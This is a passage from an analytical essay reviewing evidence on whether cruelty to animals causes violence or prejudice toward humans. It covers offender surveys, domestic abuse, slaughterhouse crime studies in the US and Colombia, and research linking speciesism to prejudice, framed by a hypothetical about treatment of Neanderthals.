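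Vähä-Aho and Kaakinen avoided the problems of prison samples by surveying 5,674 Finnish pupils, most of them aged 15 or 16, at 74 schools. About 5% had deliberately hurt an animal. These pupils were more likely to bully others and to commit non-violent offences, but not more likely to commit violent ones. Bullying also hurts people, so the survey does link cruelty to animals with cruelty to humans, but it suggests that cruelty to animals is not a step towards serious violence.

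Surveys differ on which crimes are most closely associated with cruelty to animals. Among almost 42,000 American adults, it was robbing or mugging people. Among Swiss pupils, cruelty to animals was more closely associated with serious violence, vandalism and serious property crime than with shoplifting. Longobardi and Badenes-Ribera conclude that both hypotheses, graduation and a shared cause, have some support. But their case for graduation rests largely on the prison studies, and the prospective studies that measured the most about each child support a shared cause. Walters (2024) has since added a third hypothesis, "antecedent lifestyle", in *The animal cruelty-delinquency relationship*, so researchers are still debating the explanation.

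Researchers may disagree partly because they put very different acts in one category. Patterson-Kane separates a large group of people who hurt animals out of ignorance or anger, and who are mostly not disturbed, from a small group who do it repeatedly, deliberately and with their own hands, often to pets. The connection with violence against people seems stronger in the small group. Similarly, in an old review of 15 studies, the five that detected a connection had measured repeated violence and the other ten had not. If people do progress from hurting animals to hurting people, it is probably only a few who were already unusual, and we can learn little from them about how guarding Neanderthals would change an ordinary soldier.

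### Pets in violent homes

The overlap between cruelty to animals and family violence is much harder to doubt. Reese and colleagues cite studies in which 47% to 71% of women in domestic violence shelters said their partners had abused or threatened their pets. In another study, 53% of abused women reported cruelty to their pets, compared with 13% of women who had not been abused.

These last two figures show why a vet or a social worker should take an injured pet seriously. Suppose that one woman in ten is living with a violent partner. Among 1,000 women with pets, 100 have violent partners, and 53 of them report cruelty to a pet, as do 117 of the other 900. If a vet knows only that someone in the home has been cruel to the pet, the chance that the woman is a victim is 53 in 170, or about 31%. In homes without such cruelty it is about 6%. A vet who assumed that the woman was a victim would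 be wrong more often than right, but asking a few careful questions would take little effort. Jegatheesan and colleagues call violence to animals a strong predictor of violence to people, but warn against assuming that one always accompanies the other.

None of this requires the cruelty to cause the violence. A man who wants to control his wife may hit her and also threaten her dog, and taking the dog away would not make him less violent. In Detroit, some of the neighbours and relatives who hurt a dog may have been angry with its owner. Cruelty can be a warning sign if it merely accompanies violence, but a prudential argument for treating animals well depends on the cruelty causing the violence.

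But cruelty to pets does harm humans in another way. Jegatheesan and colleagues report that victims often delay leaving a violent partner because they fear for their animals, and few shelters accept pets. They add that children who witness cruelty are more likely to abuse animals and people, sometimes by copying what they saw. The first harm arises because the victims love their animals, not because the abuser has become more callous. If some humans had Neanderthal friends or relatives, a government or a violent husband could similarly control those humans by threatening the Neanderthals.

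### Cruelty that is legal

Most of these researchers use a definition from the psychologist Frank Ascione, which describes animal abuse as "socially unacceptable" behaviour that intentionally causes unnecessary suffering or death. Gullone explains that this approach leaves out ordinary farming, even when farmers cut off pigs' tails without an anaesthetic. Vähä-Aho and Kaakinen removed from their count pupils whose answers clearly referred to hunting. So a boy counts as an abuser for shooting a neighbour's dog but not for wounding a moose during the hunting season.

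This makes sense for psychologists who want to identify troubled children, but it means that every abuser in the studies has broken a rule. It is less surprising, then, that many have broken others. *The Other Criminalities of Animal Freeze-Killers*, for example, concerns poachers who dazzled deer with a spotlight to make them easier to shoot. They were arrested for violent crime at almost twice the rate of comparable American men, and for property crime at almost three times the rate. Licensed hunters also kill deer, sometimes with more suffering, but with a permit and in daylight. To find out whether killing deer makes men violent, researchers would need to compare the poachers with licensed hunters rather than with men in general.

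Mistreatment of a whole species would probably be legal, and many people would consider it normal. The soldiers who cleared the Neanderthals' valley would be following orders, and a soldier who let a family escape might be the one who got a criminal record. If cruelty and crime are linked only by a general tendency to break rules, there is no reason to expect the soldiers who obeyed to become more violent at home.

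Kant's argument also applies to legal cruelty. A soldier carrying out a lawful eviction would have to ignore a Neanderthal child's screams, just as the dog-beater ignores the howling. He might have to do this every day for years, while many of the people in the surveys had hurt an animal only once or twice, so he could become far more hardened than they did. If thousands of others had the same job, even a slight hardening in each could lead to harm to many humans.

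On the other hand, social approval might protect the soldier. Gullone draws on the psychologist Albert Bandura's account of how people with normal moral standards do terrible things. They tell themselves that the act serves a good purpose, or they lower the victim's status, for instance by calling an animal a pest. If the soldier sincerely saw Neanderthals as pests, he might have little sympathy to suppress and could go home unchanged. But he would also have learned a way of thinking that can be applied to humans, since governments have often called human minorities vermin before attacking them.

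The studies of offenders cannot show which of these possibilities is right because they leave out people who harm animals in ways society permits. Faunalytics' *Violence Against Human And Nonhuman Animals* criticizes this omission and calls for research on hunting and slaughter as well. Slaughterhouse workers kill lawfully and for a living, so they resemble the soldiers in the valley more than people with police records for beating dogs do.

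## Crime in communities with slaughterhouses

A worker who stuns cattle may legally kill hundreds of animals in a shift, on a schedule and under supervision. If Kant was right that people harden themselves by ignoring suffering, slaughterhouse workers should become hardened too, including those who had never enjoyed cruelty.

The novelist Upton Sinclair thought slaughterhouse work made men violent. In *The Jungle*, his novel about Chicago's stockyards, the police have to break up fights at two in the morning because, Sinclair explains, "men who have to crack the heads of animals all day" get into the habit and practise on their friends and families. Fitzgerald, Kalof and Dietz (2009), in *Slaughterhouses and Increased Crime Rates*, call this the Sinclair hypothesis and the extra crime they believe they found a "Sinclair effect". They also cite the criminologist Piers Beirne, who argued that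 people who hold power over animals at work, and keep a social distance from them, are more likely to be violent elsewhere. Researchers have made similar claims about soldiers and prison guards. Some have also argued that executions lead to more murders by making killing seem legitimate, but studies have had mixed results.

### Towns that gained a plant

In the late twentieth century, American meat companies moved many of their slaughterhouses from cities to small rural towns, and crime often rose after a plant arrived. In *Fast Food Nation*, the journalist Eric Schlosser describes Lexington, Nebraska, a town of about 7,000 people where the company IBP opened a slaughterhouse in 1990. A year later Lexington had the highest crime rate in the state.

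Researchers who studied towns with slaughterhouses mostly attributed the crime to causes other than the killing of animals. They suggested that the plants attracted young single men, who commit more crime than other people, and that the towns grew so fast that residents no longer knew their neighbours. They also pointed to high turnover, which meant there were always former workers without a job. Many local people and officials blamed immigrants. Fitzgerald and colleagues doubt that the newcomers were mostly single men, because slaughterhouses offer work all year and pay enough for workers to bring their families.

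Studies of single towns usually don't compare their crime rates with those elsewhere. Artz, Orazem and Otto (2005), in *Measuring the Impact of Meat Packing and Processing Facilities*, cite earlier work on Louisa County, Iowa, where residents had complained about crime after a packing plant arrived. Violent crime there rose 56% between 1980 and 1990, compared with 49% statewide and an average of 168% in seven counties that had lost their packing plants.

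### The search for a Sinclair effect

Fitzgerald and colleagues compared 581 rural American counties from 1994 to 2002. None bordered a metropolitan area, and all were in states with "right-to-work" laws, which limit the power of unions. Most of the slaughterhouse industry had moved to these states. For each county and year, the team recorded how many people worked in slaughterhouses, excluding poultry plants, and how many arrests and crime reports the police logged.

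Their method, known as fixed effects, compares each county with itself in other years, so features that don't change, such as location, cannot produce the result. They also allowed for unemployment, poverty, migration, ethnic make-up and the number of young men. They ran the same analysis on five other industries: steel forging, truck trailers, metal stamping for vehicles, sign-making and industrial laundries. They chose these for their low pay, repetitive or dangerous work and many immigrant workers. If slaughterhouses raised crime and the other industries did not, killing would be a plausible cause.

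In the abstract, Fitzgerald and colleagues report that slaughterhouse jobs increased total arrests and arrests for violent crime, rape and other sex offences. They analysed 1994–97 and the whole period separately, and neither analysis produced all four increases. For each type of crime, they published the ratio by which one extra slaughterhouse worker multiplies it. Raising that ratio to the power of 175 gives the effect of an average-sized plant, which has 175 workers. An asterisk marks a result unlikely to arise by chance.

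| Change with 175 more slaughterhouse workers | 1994–97 | 1994–2002 |
|---|---|---|
| All arrests | +8.3%* | −11.4%* |
| Arrests for violent crime | +3.9%* | −10.3%* |
| Arrests for rape | +1.0% | +5.9%* |
| Arrests for other sex offences | +1.5% | +3.6%* |
| Arrests for offences against the family | +4.0% | −6.0%* |
| Reports of rape | +0.1% | −11.5%* |
| Reports of assault | −0.1% | −12.3%* |

Over the whole period, counties had fewer total arrests and fewer violent arrests when they had more slaughterhouse workers. Arrests for rape rose, although reports of rape fell. Victims may have become more afraid to come forward, but the police may also have started solving more of the reported cases. Fitzgerald and colleagues note that fast-growing towns often hire more police. They had expected family violence to rise, but the table does not include it because the official category of "offences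 against the family" covers only non-violent acts.

They attribute the reversal to a change in 1998, when the Census Bureau began classifying small custom plants, which kill animals for their owners to eat, as slaughterhouses. The number of slaughterhouses per county jumped from 0.28 to 0.47. But the analysis uses the number of workers, which rose only from an average of 63.3 per county to 64.9. It is hard to see how one or two extra workers per county could turn an 8% rise in arrests into an 11% fall. Random errors in counting workers would normally pull the result towards zero, not produce a strong effect in the opposite direction.

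Fitzgerald and colleagues also ran a simpler analysis of the whole period, in which each worker adds a fixed amount of crime instead of a percentage. They combined several offences into one scale for arrests and another for crime reports, and found that an average plant raised arrests by about 3% and reports by about 4%. Both analyses used the same counties, years and controls, including the years with the custom plants, but the simpler one mostly found more crime and the other mostly found less. The result therefore seems to depend on the statistical model and on how the offences are grouped.

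### A sixfold rise in arrests

Fitzgerald and colleagues write that 4,000 slaughterhouse workers would increase total arrests by about 2%, but their ratio for 1994–97 implies that arrests would be about six times as high. Each worker multiplies arrests by 1.000454, and 1.000454 to the power of 4,000 is about 6.1. They seem to have multiplied 0.000454 by 4,000, which gives 1.8, and read this as 1.8% instead of 180%. They make the same mistake with violent arrests, reporting a rise of about 140% as "nearly 1%".

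A sixfold rise is not believable, and neither is the corresponding result for the whole period, a 94% fall in arrests with 4,000 workers. In the model, each extra worker changes crime by the same percentage, whether the county has ten slaughterhouse workers or several thousand. That may be roughly right for small plants, but it is clearly wrong for the largest.

Even the 8% rise in arrests for an average plant looks strange as an actual number. The average county in the study had about 13,600 residents and 456 arrests a year, so an 8% rise is around 38 extra arrests a year, or one for every five slaughterhouse workers. Only about one extra arrest every two years would be for violent crime, a category that excludes minor assaults. If the work taught men to be violent, most of the extra arrests should be for violence.

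The model also gives odd results for the other industries. Over the whole period, industrial laundries were associated with significantly more arrests, and an extra 175 laundry workers would raise the total by almost half, though nobody has suggested that laundry work causes crime. In 1994–97, each extra worker in metal stamping was associated with 7% more reports of rape, which would mean a roughly 200,000-fold increase for 175 workers. The 7% figure could be a misprint. If it is correct, the model can produce a large and statistically significant effect where there is almost certainly none.

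Some of the employment figures may also be rough. The largest slaughterhouse workforce in any county is 3,750 in most years but 7,500 in 1999 and 2000. These numbers are the midpoints of two size bands, 2,500–4,999 and 5,000–9,999, which the Census Bureau uses when an exact count would reveal a company's private data. If the team used midpoints, a workforce that grew from 4,990 to 5,010 would appear to double. False jumps like this especially distort an analysis that depends on changes within each county.

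Other writers often repeat the findings without mentioning these difficulties. For example, OnLabor's *For slaughterhouse workers physical injuries are only the beginning* quotes the four increases from the abstract when discussing whether slaughterhouse work leads people to harm others.

### Little effect, or too little data

Artz, Orazem and Otto (2007) reached a different conclusion in *Measuring the Impact of Meat Packing and Processing Facilities in Nonmetropolitan Counties*. They compared rural counties in 23 Midwestern and Southern states from 1990 to 2000 and found that growth in the meat industry had little impact on crime. The three economists wanted to know whether meat plants benefit rural economies, while Fitzgerald and colleagues tested whether killing animals has social effects. The National Pork Producers Council partly funded the 2007 study.

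Their 2005 version covers 858 counties in 12 Midwestern states. They tested whether crime grew faster in counties where the meat industry's share of jobs was growing than in similar counties without the industry. To make the comparison fairer, they gave more weight to counties that had no plant but seemed well suited to one. They found no significant effect on violent or property crime, whether a county gained a plant, lost one or had one throughout.

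This is weaker evidence against a Sinclair effect than it sounds. For plants that slaughter cattle, pigs and other livestock, the best estimate is that a 1% increase in their share of jobs slows the growth of violent crime by 1.25%. In a county with an average packing workforce of 135, that increase is little more than one job. But the margin of error is about 30 percentage points in either direction, so even a very large effect would have gone undetected.

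Artz and colleagues compared slaughter plants with plants that only process meat, where workers cut up carcasses, render fat or make frozen meals. Workers at both handle dead flesh in unpleasant conditions, but only slaughter plants kill animals. If killing makes people violent, as the Sinclair hypothesis holds, violent crime should grow faster around slaughter plants. The estimates for the two kinds of plant did not clearly differ, but they were too imprecise to be strong evidence against the hypothesis.

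*The Slaughterhouse, Social Disorganization, and Violent Crime in Rural Communities* (Jacques, 2015) compared rural counties that had a slaughterhouse with counties that did not. Counties with a slaughterhouse had more arrests overall, and more for rape and for offences against the family. The result for family offences contradicts what Fitzgerald and colleagues found for 1994–2002. Comparing different counties rules out fewer other explanations than following the same county over time, because companies choose where to build. A town that accepts a slaughterhouse when its neighbours refuse may already have been poorer or more troubled.

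### When Colombia closed its slaughterhouses

Colombia is a better test because the government, not the meat companies, started the change. In 2007 it issued new rules for inspecting and supervising meat production, summarized in the Animal Legal & Historical Center's *Decreto 1500 de 2007* (2007). More than 400 slaughterhouses that didn't meet the rules eventually closed, some much earlier than others.

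*Slaughterhouse Closures and Reduced Crime Rates*, a 2025 working paper, studies crime in Colombian municipalities between 2005 and 2024. It compares the change in a municipality's crime rate after its slaughterhouses closed with the change over the same years in municipalities without a closure. Assault and theft fell significantly where every slaughterhouse had closed, and stayed lower. There were no major changes in property crime or in unemployment among young men.

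Habituation to killing could explain the fall in assaults, since killing cows may make a man readier to hit someone, but it less obviously explains the fall in theft. The working paper counts theft as a crime between people and treats property crime separately, so some of the thefts were probably muggings, which require a willingness to frighten or hurt. Other causes more easily explain the fall in both crimes. Livestock dealers carry cash, and a slaughterhouse brings strangers into town on market days. When it closes, there may be fewer people to rob and fewer drunken fights. The working paper allows for both an effect of killing and an economic one.

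The loss of slaughterhouse jobs probably did not reduce crime by itself. *Job Loss, Credit, and Crime in Colombia* (Khanna, Medina and colleagues) found that people who lost their jobs in mass layoffs in Medellín became more likely to be arrested, as did other young people in their families. If layoffs have the same effect in small towns, the closures should have increased crime there, unless the unemployed workers moved away.

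The closures were also not spread evenly across the country. A debate recorded by Colombia's upper house (Senado de la República, 2019) concerned closures in municipalities of categories 4, 5 and 6, the smaller and poorer ones in the official ranking. Crime in these places may have changed differently from crime in larger towns for other reasons. For instance, the war with the FARC guerrillas formally ended in 2016, and peace changed life most in the rural areas where the fighting had been. New policing could also matter, because it can reduce a similar pair of crimes without any slaughterhouse closing. *The Economic Value of Crime Control* found that new police stations in Colombian cities reduced robberies and personal injuries but not homicides.

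It is unclear how much killing stopped. *Deforestation, market linkages, and health* (2026) examined the same reform and found that the national cattle herd stayed the same size. After closures, doctor visits for digestive diseases rose by 8.7% and visits for infectious and parasitic diseases by 12.4%, probably because people began slaughtering animals informally. If residents were killing cattle in yards, with worse tools and no inspector, the Sinclair hypothesis gives little reason to expect fewer assaults.

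The rest of the killing presumably moved to bigger plants elsewhere. Researchers could test whether assaults rose in the towns that received the extra animals, as they should have if killing causes crime. Such a rise would also exaggerate the benefit in the original comparison if those towns were part of it. Suppose assaults fell by 5% in a town that lost its slaughterhouse and rose by 5% in the town that took over its work. A researcher who compared the two would report a benefit of about 10%, although crime had only moved from one town to the other.

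Colombia has since started to reverse course. A 2023 decree lets some of the smallest municipalities open plants for local consumption if they have no larger slaughterhouse, according to El Heraldo's *Reapertura de mataderos municipales* (2023). If assaults and thefts rise again when these plants open, it will be harder to attribute the earlier fall to peace or policing. But a rise in both would not show whether the cause was the killing or the cash and crowds that come with a cattle market.

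### Harm to the workers

Slaughterhouse work may harm the people who do it even if they never hurt anyone else. Slade and Alleyne (2021) found only 14 studies that met the criteria for their review, *The psychological impact of slaughterhouse employment*, including research on how common mental disorders are among the workers and how they cope. OnLabor reports that slaughterhouse workers suffer serious psychological distress significantly more often than the general population, and that researchers have linked the work to drug and alcohol abuse.

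However, the general population is a poor comparison for slaughterhouse workers. Faunalytics' *Animals Aren't The Only Victims In Slaughterhouses* describes a workforce that is mostly poor and has limited education, works long shifts in unhygienic conditions and quits often. In the United States, these workers suffer two amputations a week. Such a job might make anyone depressed, even if it didn't involve slaughter.

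If killing contributes to the distress, that counts somewhat against the idea that it hardens people. Someone who has nightmares about the animals he kills has not lost his sympathy for them. He might still become violent at home because he drinks to forget, but that is a different mechanism with different remedies. Counselling or shorter shifts could help a distressed worker but might do little for one who had stopped caring.

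This harm bears on human self-interest even if it has no effect on crime. A government that ordered soldiers to kill or drive out Neanderthals would expose them to the same kind of harm, and probably to worse, since their victims could plead with them. The soldiers would suffer it even if the Neanderthals never fought back and had nothing to sell. It might not be enough to change a government's mind, since governments have long accepted that war damages their own soldiers.

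### Killing or bad jobs

County figures could miss a real Sinclair effect because most slaughterhouse employees do not kill anything. In a large plant, a few workers stun and bleed the animals, while the rest skin, cut, pack and clean. Suppose ten of a plant's 175 workers do the killing, and each would ordinarily have a 1 in 200 chance of being arrested for a violent crime each year. If killing tripled that risk, the county would have one extra violent arrest every ten years. The average county in the study by Fitzgerald and colleagues had about 13 or 14 a year. County data would therefore not reveal even a severe effect on the workers who kill, and any effect large enough to show up must involve many people who do not kill.

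Fitzgerald and colleagues accept that their study cannot show who committed the crimes or whether some slaughterhouse jobs are worse than others. To find out, researchers would need to follow individuals. They could compare workers who kill with workers who cut meat in the same plant, since both groups live in the same town, work for the same company and earn similar wages. Men who do not mind killing may choose the killing jobs, so researchers would need to check workers' records and temperament from before they started. The comparison would be better still if managers gave each new worker whichever job came open first.

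If killing animals makes people violent, slaughterhouse workers who kill should become more violent than their colleagues, and the difference should grow with time in the job, but they should not steal more. Meat cutters should change just as much if the cause is poor and dangerous work. Workers who moved from killing to packing would provide another test, because their pay and surroundings would hardly change.

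Khanna and colleagues linked employer, employee and arrest records in Medellín to follow people who had lost their jobs. Similar data could show what happens to people after they take a job killing animals, if the records distinguished them from the people who pack the meat.

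## Whether contempt for animals and prejudice against people go together

A person can think animals worthless without ever hurting one, or vote for a party that persecutes a minority without ever committing a crime, so police records and county arrest figures miss this kind of harm. Psychologists use questionnaires to test whether people who care little about animals also think badly of human minorities. If they do, and if the first attitude causes the second, a public that learned to despise Neanderthals might become harsher towards immigrants too.

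### How psychologists measure speciesism

Caviola, Everett and Faber developed a standard questionnaire in *The Moral Standing of Animals* (2018). They asked 1,108 Americans to rate 27 statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree), then kept the six that best captured a single attitude. One is "Morally, animals always count for less than humans." Others concern keeping animals in circuses, trading them like possessions, and doing medical experiments on them that nobody would do on a human. Agreeing that chimpanzees should have basic legal rights lowers a person's score. The average score was 3.64, slightly below the neutral midpoint of 4.

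Caviola and colleagues tried to leave out statements that depend on factual beliefs, because a person who thinks a pig suffers less than a baby may be wrong about pigs rather than indifferent to them. They also left out statements about food, because the answers reflected a separate attitude. Some people object to using animals in most ways but still eat them.

The scores are fairly stable. When 333 people answered again four weeks later, their first and second scores correlated at 0.88, where 1 would be a perfect match. *An Investigation of Meat Eating in Samples from Australia and Germany* (Northrope, Howell and colleagues, 2024) found that answers to the six statements were also consistent with one another in those two countries. But since most people rank humans above animals to some extent, the questionnaire mainly shows who does so more than others.

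### The link with racism, sexism and homophobia

In another study, Caviola and colleagues gave 242 Americans the speciesism questionnaire along with established ones for racism, sexism and homophobia. The racism questionnaire included the statement that Black people are "getting too demanding in their push for equal rights". Speciesism correlated with racism (0.32), sexism (0.41) and homophobia (0.17).

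Squaring the correlations shows that speciesism shares about 10% of its variation with racism, 17% with sexism, and 3% with homophobia. If the scores follow bell curves, someone with above-average speciesism has about a 60% chance of also having above-average racism, compared with 50% if the two were unrelated. The link is real, but too weak to reliably predict a person's racism from their views on animals.

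People who are prejudiced against one human group tend to be prejudiced against others. Psychologists often explain this with social dominance orientation, a preference for some groups standing above others. One statement used to measure it is "Superior groups should dominate inferior groups." A person who likes hierarchy in general may want white people above Black people, men above women and humans above animals, without any of these views causing another.

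Dhont, Hodson and colleagues (2014), in *Social Dominance Orientation Connects Prejudicial Human-Human and Human-Animal Relations*, tested this explanation on 191 Canadian students. Speciesism correlated at 0.34 with prejudice against immigrants and ethnic minorities. Social dominance orientation correlated at 0.56 with speciesism and 0.45 with ethnic prejudice. If social dominance orientation were the only link between speciesism and ethnic prejudice, their correlation would be 0.56 × 0.45, or about 0.25, which is most of the 0.34. After adjusting for social dominance orientation, the remaining correlation was 0.12, small enough to be due to chance.

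Dhont, Hodson and Leite repeated the test in three more countries (*Common Ideological Roots of Speciesism and Generalized Ethnic Prejudice*), and Caviola and colleagues repeated it with their American data.

| Sample | Prejudice measured | Correlation with speciesism | After allowing for social dominance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 191 Canadian students | Ethnic | 0.34 | 0.12 |
| 118 Belgian students | Ethnic | 0.32 | 0.13 |
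| 198 British students and parents | Ethnic | 0.19 | 0.00 |
| 573 white Americans | Ethnic | 0.21 | 0.04 |
| 242 Americans | Racism | 0.32 | 0.01 |
| 242 Americans | Sexism | 0.41 | 0.20 |
| 242 Americans | Homophobia | 0.17 | 0.04 |

The remaining correlations in the Canadian and Belgian samples are small, but the samples include too few people to rule out a modest link. The link with sexism clearly remains, perhaps partly because men scored almost a full point higher than women on speciesism and also tend to score higher on sexism. A later study by Lynne Jackson, which Jaeger (2024) describes in *Prejudice Across Species Lines*, found that some link with prejudice against marginalized groups remained after allowing for social dominance.

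The preference for hierarchy is also hard to separate from prejudice. Someone who agrees that "some groups of people are simply inferior to other groups", another statement from these questionnaires, has come close to expressing racism. So when researchers control for social dominance, they may be removing part of the prejudice they want to explain. Dhont and colleagues tested whether ethnic prejudice could instead explain the link between social dominance and speciesism. They found that it could not, which makes it less likely that the social dominance scale measures only ethnic prejudice.

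Lack of sympathy may be a second common cause. In the American data, people who reported more concern for others in trouble were less speciesist (a correlation of −0.46), and most of this link remained after Caviola and colleagues controlled for social dominance. Concern for people therefore predicted speciesism better than racism did. Kant would have expected roughly this, but a survey cannot show whether cruelty had weakened anyone's sympathy. Northrope and colleagues note that empathy for animals and empathy for people are related but separate, so someone can have much of one and little of the other.

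### Forty-six countries and a Dutch panel

Students and people paid to fill in questionnaires online are not typical of the public. Jaeger instead used a 2008 European survey of 56,759 people in 46 countries. Interviewers asked them whether "humans were meant to rule over nature", and which of 15 groups they would not want as neighbours.

People who did not want neighbours of another race were more likely to agree with a statement supporting human rule over nature. Their odds of giving a more approving answer were 28% higher, or 22% higher after Jaeger adjusted for sex, age, education, income, religion and politics. If half of everyone else agreed, 28% higher odds would mean that 56% of the people with this racial prejudice agreed. The statement is a rough measure of contempt for animals, because someone who takes it from the Bible may think that ruling over nature includes a duty to care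 for it.

Belief in human rule was associated with prejudice against neighbours from marginalized groups, such as immigrants, Jews and gay people, but not with a general dislike of the other groups on the list, including large families, heavy drinkers and political extremists. This fits the idea that a wish to keep low-status groups low, rather than a dislike of people in general, connects prejudice with belief in human rule. Prejudice against Christians was an exception, because it had a fairly strong link with belief in human rule even though Christians are the majority in most of Europe. However, the survey also included Turkey and Azerbaijan, where Christians are a small minority.

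Jaeger also studied 1,566 Dutch people who had answered questions about immigrants in February 2012 and about meat that October. The gap is useful because people who answer everything in one sitting may try to sound consistent. Participants with more prejudice against immigrants thought better of meat from conventional farms, felt less discomfort and shame about it, and ate more of it. None of the correlations was much above 0.2, so the attitudes shared at most about 5% of their variation. Eight of the 11 links remained after Jaeger allowed for gender, education, politics and similar factors. A typical difference in prejudice (one standard deviation) went with about one extra day of eating chicken, pork or beef every four weeks, on top of about 17, counting each meat separately.

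Jaeger warns that a link can be real without being important. Prejudice against people may be one of the weaker predictors of how someone treats animals, and each attitude probably has its own causes.

### Feeling close to animals

A person can avoid despising animals without feeling affection for them. *Solidarity with Animals* (Amiot and Bastian, 2017) measured affection, using statements such as "I feel a strong bond toward other animals". Amiot and Bastian expected people who felt this bond to be less prejudiced against other humans, because a person who includes animals in "us" should have no trouble including foreigners.

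Their evidence from 172 Americans is weak. Solidarity with animals had a correlation of −0.15 with racism, just short of statistical significance, which means the two share about 2% of their variation. The correlation with prejudice against old people was stronger, at −0.27. Solidarity was not significantly linked with sexism in the whole sample. Women with more solidarity scored lower on two of the three sexism measures, but among men the correlations were slightly positive and could easily be due to chance. When researchers divide a sample after finding nothing in the whole, some of the patterns they find will be due to chance.

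In a separate group of 148 students in Montreal, solidarity with animals was unrelated to solidarity with humans (a correlation of −0.02). This counts against the hope that love of animals leads to love of people. It also counts against the worry, which Birhane and van Dijk raised about robots, that concern for other beings distracts from concern for humans. If it did, the students who felt closest to animals should have felt more distant from people.

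### What could cause the link

These surveys show which attitudes occur in the same people, and at least three explanations fit them.

A common cause could produce both contempt for animals and prejudice against people. If some people look down on animals and minorities because they like hierarchy or lack sympathy, they will do so however either group is treated. Treating animals better would then do nothing for minorities, so it would not serve humanity's own interest in this way.

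Contempt could instead spread from animals to people. According to the psychologists Kimberly Costello and Gordon Hodson, people can degrade a minority by comparing it to animals only because they already think animals are worth little. Dhont and colleagues quote the psychologist Scott Plous, who argued that treating people like animals "would lose its meaning if animals were treated well". "Neanderthal" is already an insult. In a country where the law let anyone evict real Neanderthals, calling a human minority Neanderthals would suggest that they could be evicted too. If this explanation is right, humans have a selfish reason to treat another species well.

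Contempt could instead spread from people to animals. A child who learns that his family's servants are inferior may conclude that ranking is natural, and look down on dogs and horses too. Kindness to minorities would then benefit animals, but the reverse would not be true.

Controlling for social dominance orientation cannot show which explanation is right. If exploiting animals taught people to approve of hierarchy, and this approval then made them racist, the link between speciesism and racism would disappear among people with the same social dominance orientation, just as it would if that orientation were a common cause of both. Dhont and colleagues acknowledge that their test is statistically equivalent to a test for such a causal chain. To tell the explanations apart, researchers have to change one attitude and see whether the other changes too.

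### Likening animals to people

In 2010, Costello and Hodson had participants read a text that stressed how much animals resemble humans, then asked their opinions of immigrants. The text did not mention immigrants, but according to Dhont and colleagues, stressing the similarity significantly improved attitudes towards human outsiders. Amiot and Bastian suggest that readers begin to think of animals and humans as one large group, which also includes people they had previously looked down on.

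In 2012 Bastian, Costello, Hodson and Loughnan found that people who thought about how animals are like humans became less speciesist and showed more moral concern for marginalized human groups. Thinking about how humans are like animals did not have these effects. Both comparisons describe the same resemblance, but the first raises animals towards human status, while the second may seem to lower humans. A campaign for the Neanderthals might therefore do better to point out that Neanderthals bury their dead than to tell people outside Africa that they are part Neanderthal.

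These experiments are the best evidence that attitudes can spread from animals to people, because the text was designed to change only what participants thought about animals. But they measured opinions soon after a short exercise, so they do not show that anyone later hired an immigrant or voted differently. Costello and Hodson also worked on both studies, so a large replication by other researchers would be very useful.

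The first step, changing how people see animals, does not always work. Amiot and Bastian showed 86 students pictures of animals that resembled humans, animals that did not, or urban architecture. Those who saw the human-like animals reported more solidarity with animals than either other group. In another of their studies, with 116 people, a different way of portraying animals as more or less human-like had no effect on solidarity.

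Even if the first step works, its effect on prejudice may be small. Suppose the whole correlation of −0.15 between solidarity and racism were causal. A campaign that moved an average person to the 84th percentile of solidarity would then move them only from the 50th to about the 44th percentile of racism. The text about animals might affect attitudes to immigrants more directly, but nothing in the surveys suggests a large effect.

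The experiments also changed people's beliefs about animals, whereas the prudential question concerns the effects of mistreating them. A government that wanted the valley's copper would probably stress how different Neanderthals are from humans. If stressing similarity makes people kinder to immigrants, stressing difference might make them harsher, but few experiments last long enough to show whether the effect survives everything else a newspaper reader hears about immigrants in a week.

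### Whether contact carries over

Friendly contact between groups tends to reduce prejudice, sometimes even toward groups that had no part in the contact. Psychologists call this the secondary transfer effect. In 2009 the social psychologist Thomas Pettigrew reported from German surveys that people who had more contact with foreigners also thought better of gay people and the homeless. He suggested that their improved opinion of foreigners had spread to groups with a similar stigma. Tolerant people may also be more willing to meet foreigners, which would produce the same pattern in a survey taken at one time.

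If the effect extended across species, humans who worked or traded with Neanderthals might become more tolerant of human minorities. The nearest evidence concerns pets. Amiot and Bastian found that 64 pet owners felt more solidarity with animals in general than 50 people without pets, averaging 4.5 on a seven-point scale compared with 3.2. They cite other research in which concern for pets extended to lions, pigs, chickens and snakes, as if the pets were "ambassadors" for other animals. People who already like animals are more likely to buy a dog, so owning one may not cause their concern. This evidence also concerns only animals, and Amiot and Bastian did not compare how owners and non-owners felt about human minorities.

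Jaeger suggests that contact with human minorities might reduce prejudice against animals, but did not test this. Such contact might work by weakening social dominance orientation, the preference for hierarchy among groups. Dhont, Alain Van Hiel and Miles Hewstone followed people over time and found that contact between ethnic groups could reduce this preference. If the preference is a cause of speciesism, contempt for animals should fall with it. That would help animals, but an argument from human self-interest needs evidence of the reverse effect, that contact with animals or Neanderthals improves how people treat other humans.

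The choice of policy toward the Neanderthals is harder if humans' attitudes toward them can spread to other groups. Leaving the valley alone is the cheapest policy, but it would give humans no friendly contact from which goodwill could spread. Schools and markets would provide contact, but some of it would be hostile, and resentment could spread just as goodwill could.

### Kind to animals and cruel to people

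Nazi Germany is the best-known case of a state that protected animals while persecuting people. In April 1933, three months after Hitler took power, the government required butchers to stun animals before killing them. In November it passed a broad animal protection law that banned tormenting animals unnecessarily and limited experiments on them. Hermann Göring threatened people with concentration camps if they continued to treat animals as lifeless property.

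With a correlation of 0.3, many people can still be kind to animals and cruel to humans, so one famous exception does not refute it. Laws are also poor evidence of sympathy. Kosher butchers do not stun animals, so the Nazi law requiring stunning before slaughter was an attack on Jews as well as a protection for cattle. In 1942 the government forbade Jews to keep pets, and the diarist Victor Klemperer and his wife had their cat put down rather than hand him over.

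The Nazi case is stronger evidence against the idea that blurring the line between humans and animals protects people. The sociologist Arnold Arluke and the writer Boria Sax argued in 1992 that the Nazis blurred this line by replacing the usual ranking of all humans above all animals with one that put "Aryans" and some admired animals near the top, and Jews below many animals. This resembles thinking of humans as animals, which failed to increase moral concern in the experiments. But the Nazis also raised the status of some animals, so raising the status of one species doesn't guarantee protection for every human group.

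Milder rankings of this kind are common. *Speciesism in everyday language* (Leach, Kitchin and colleagues, 2022) analysed billions of English words from books, films, conversations and websites. Judged by the contexts in which they appeared, words for humans tended to be closer to words for concern and value than words for many animals were. Words for pets and horses also tended to be closer than words for most other animals. A society with several ranks for animals could put a new species in any of them, so Neanderthals might be treated like dogs, which people love and own, or like snakes.

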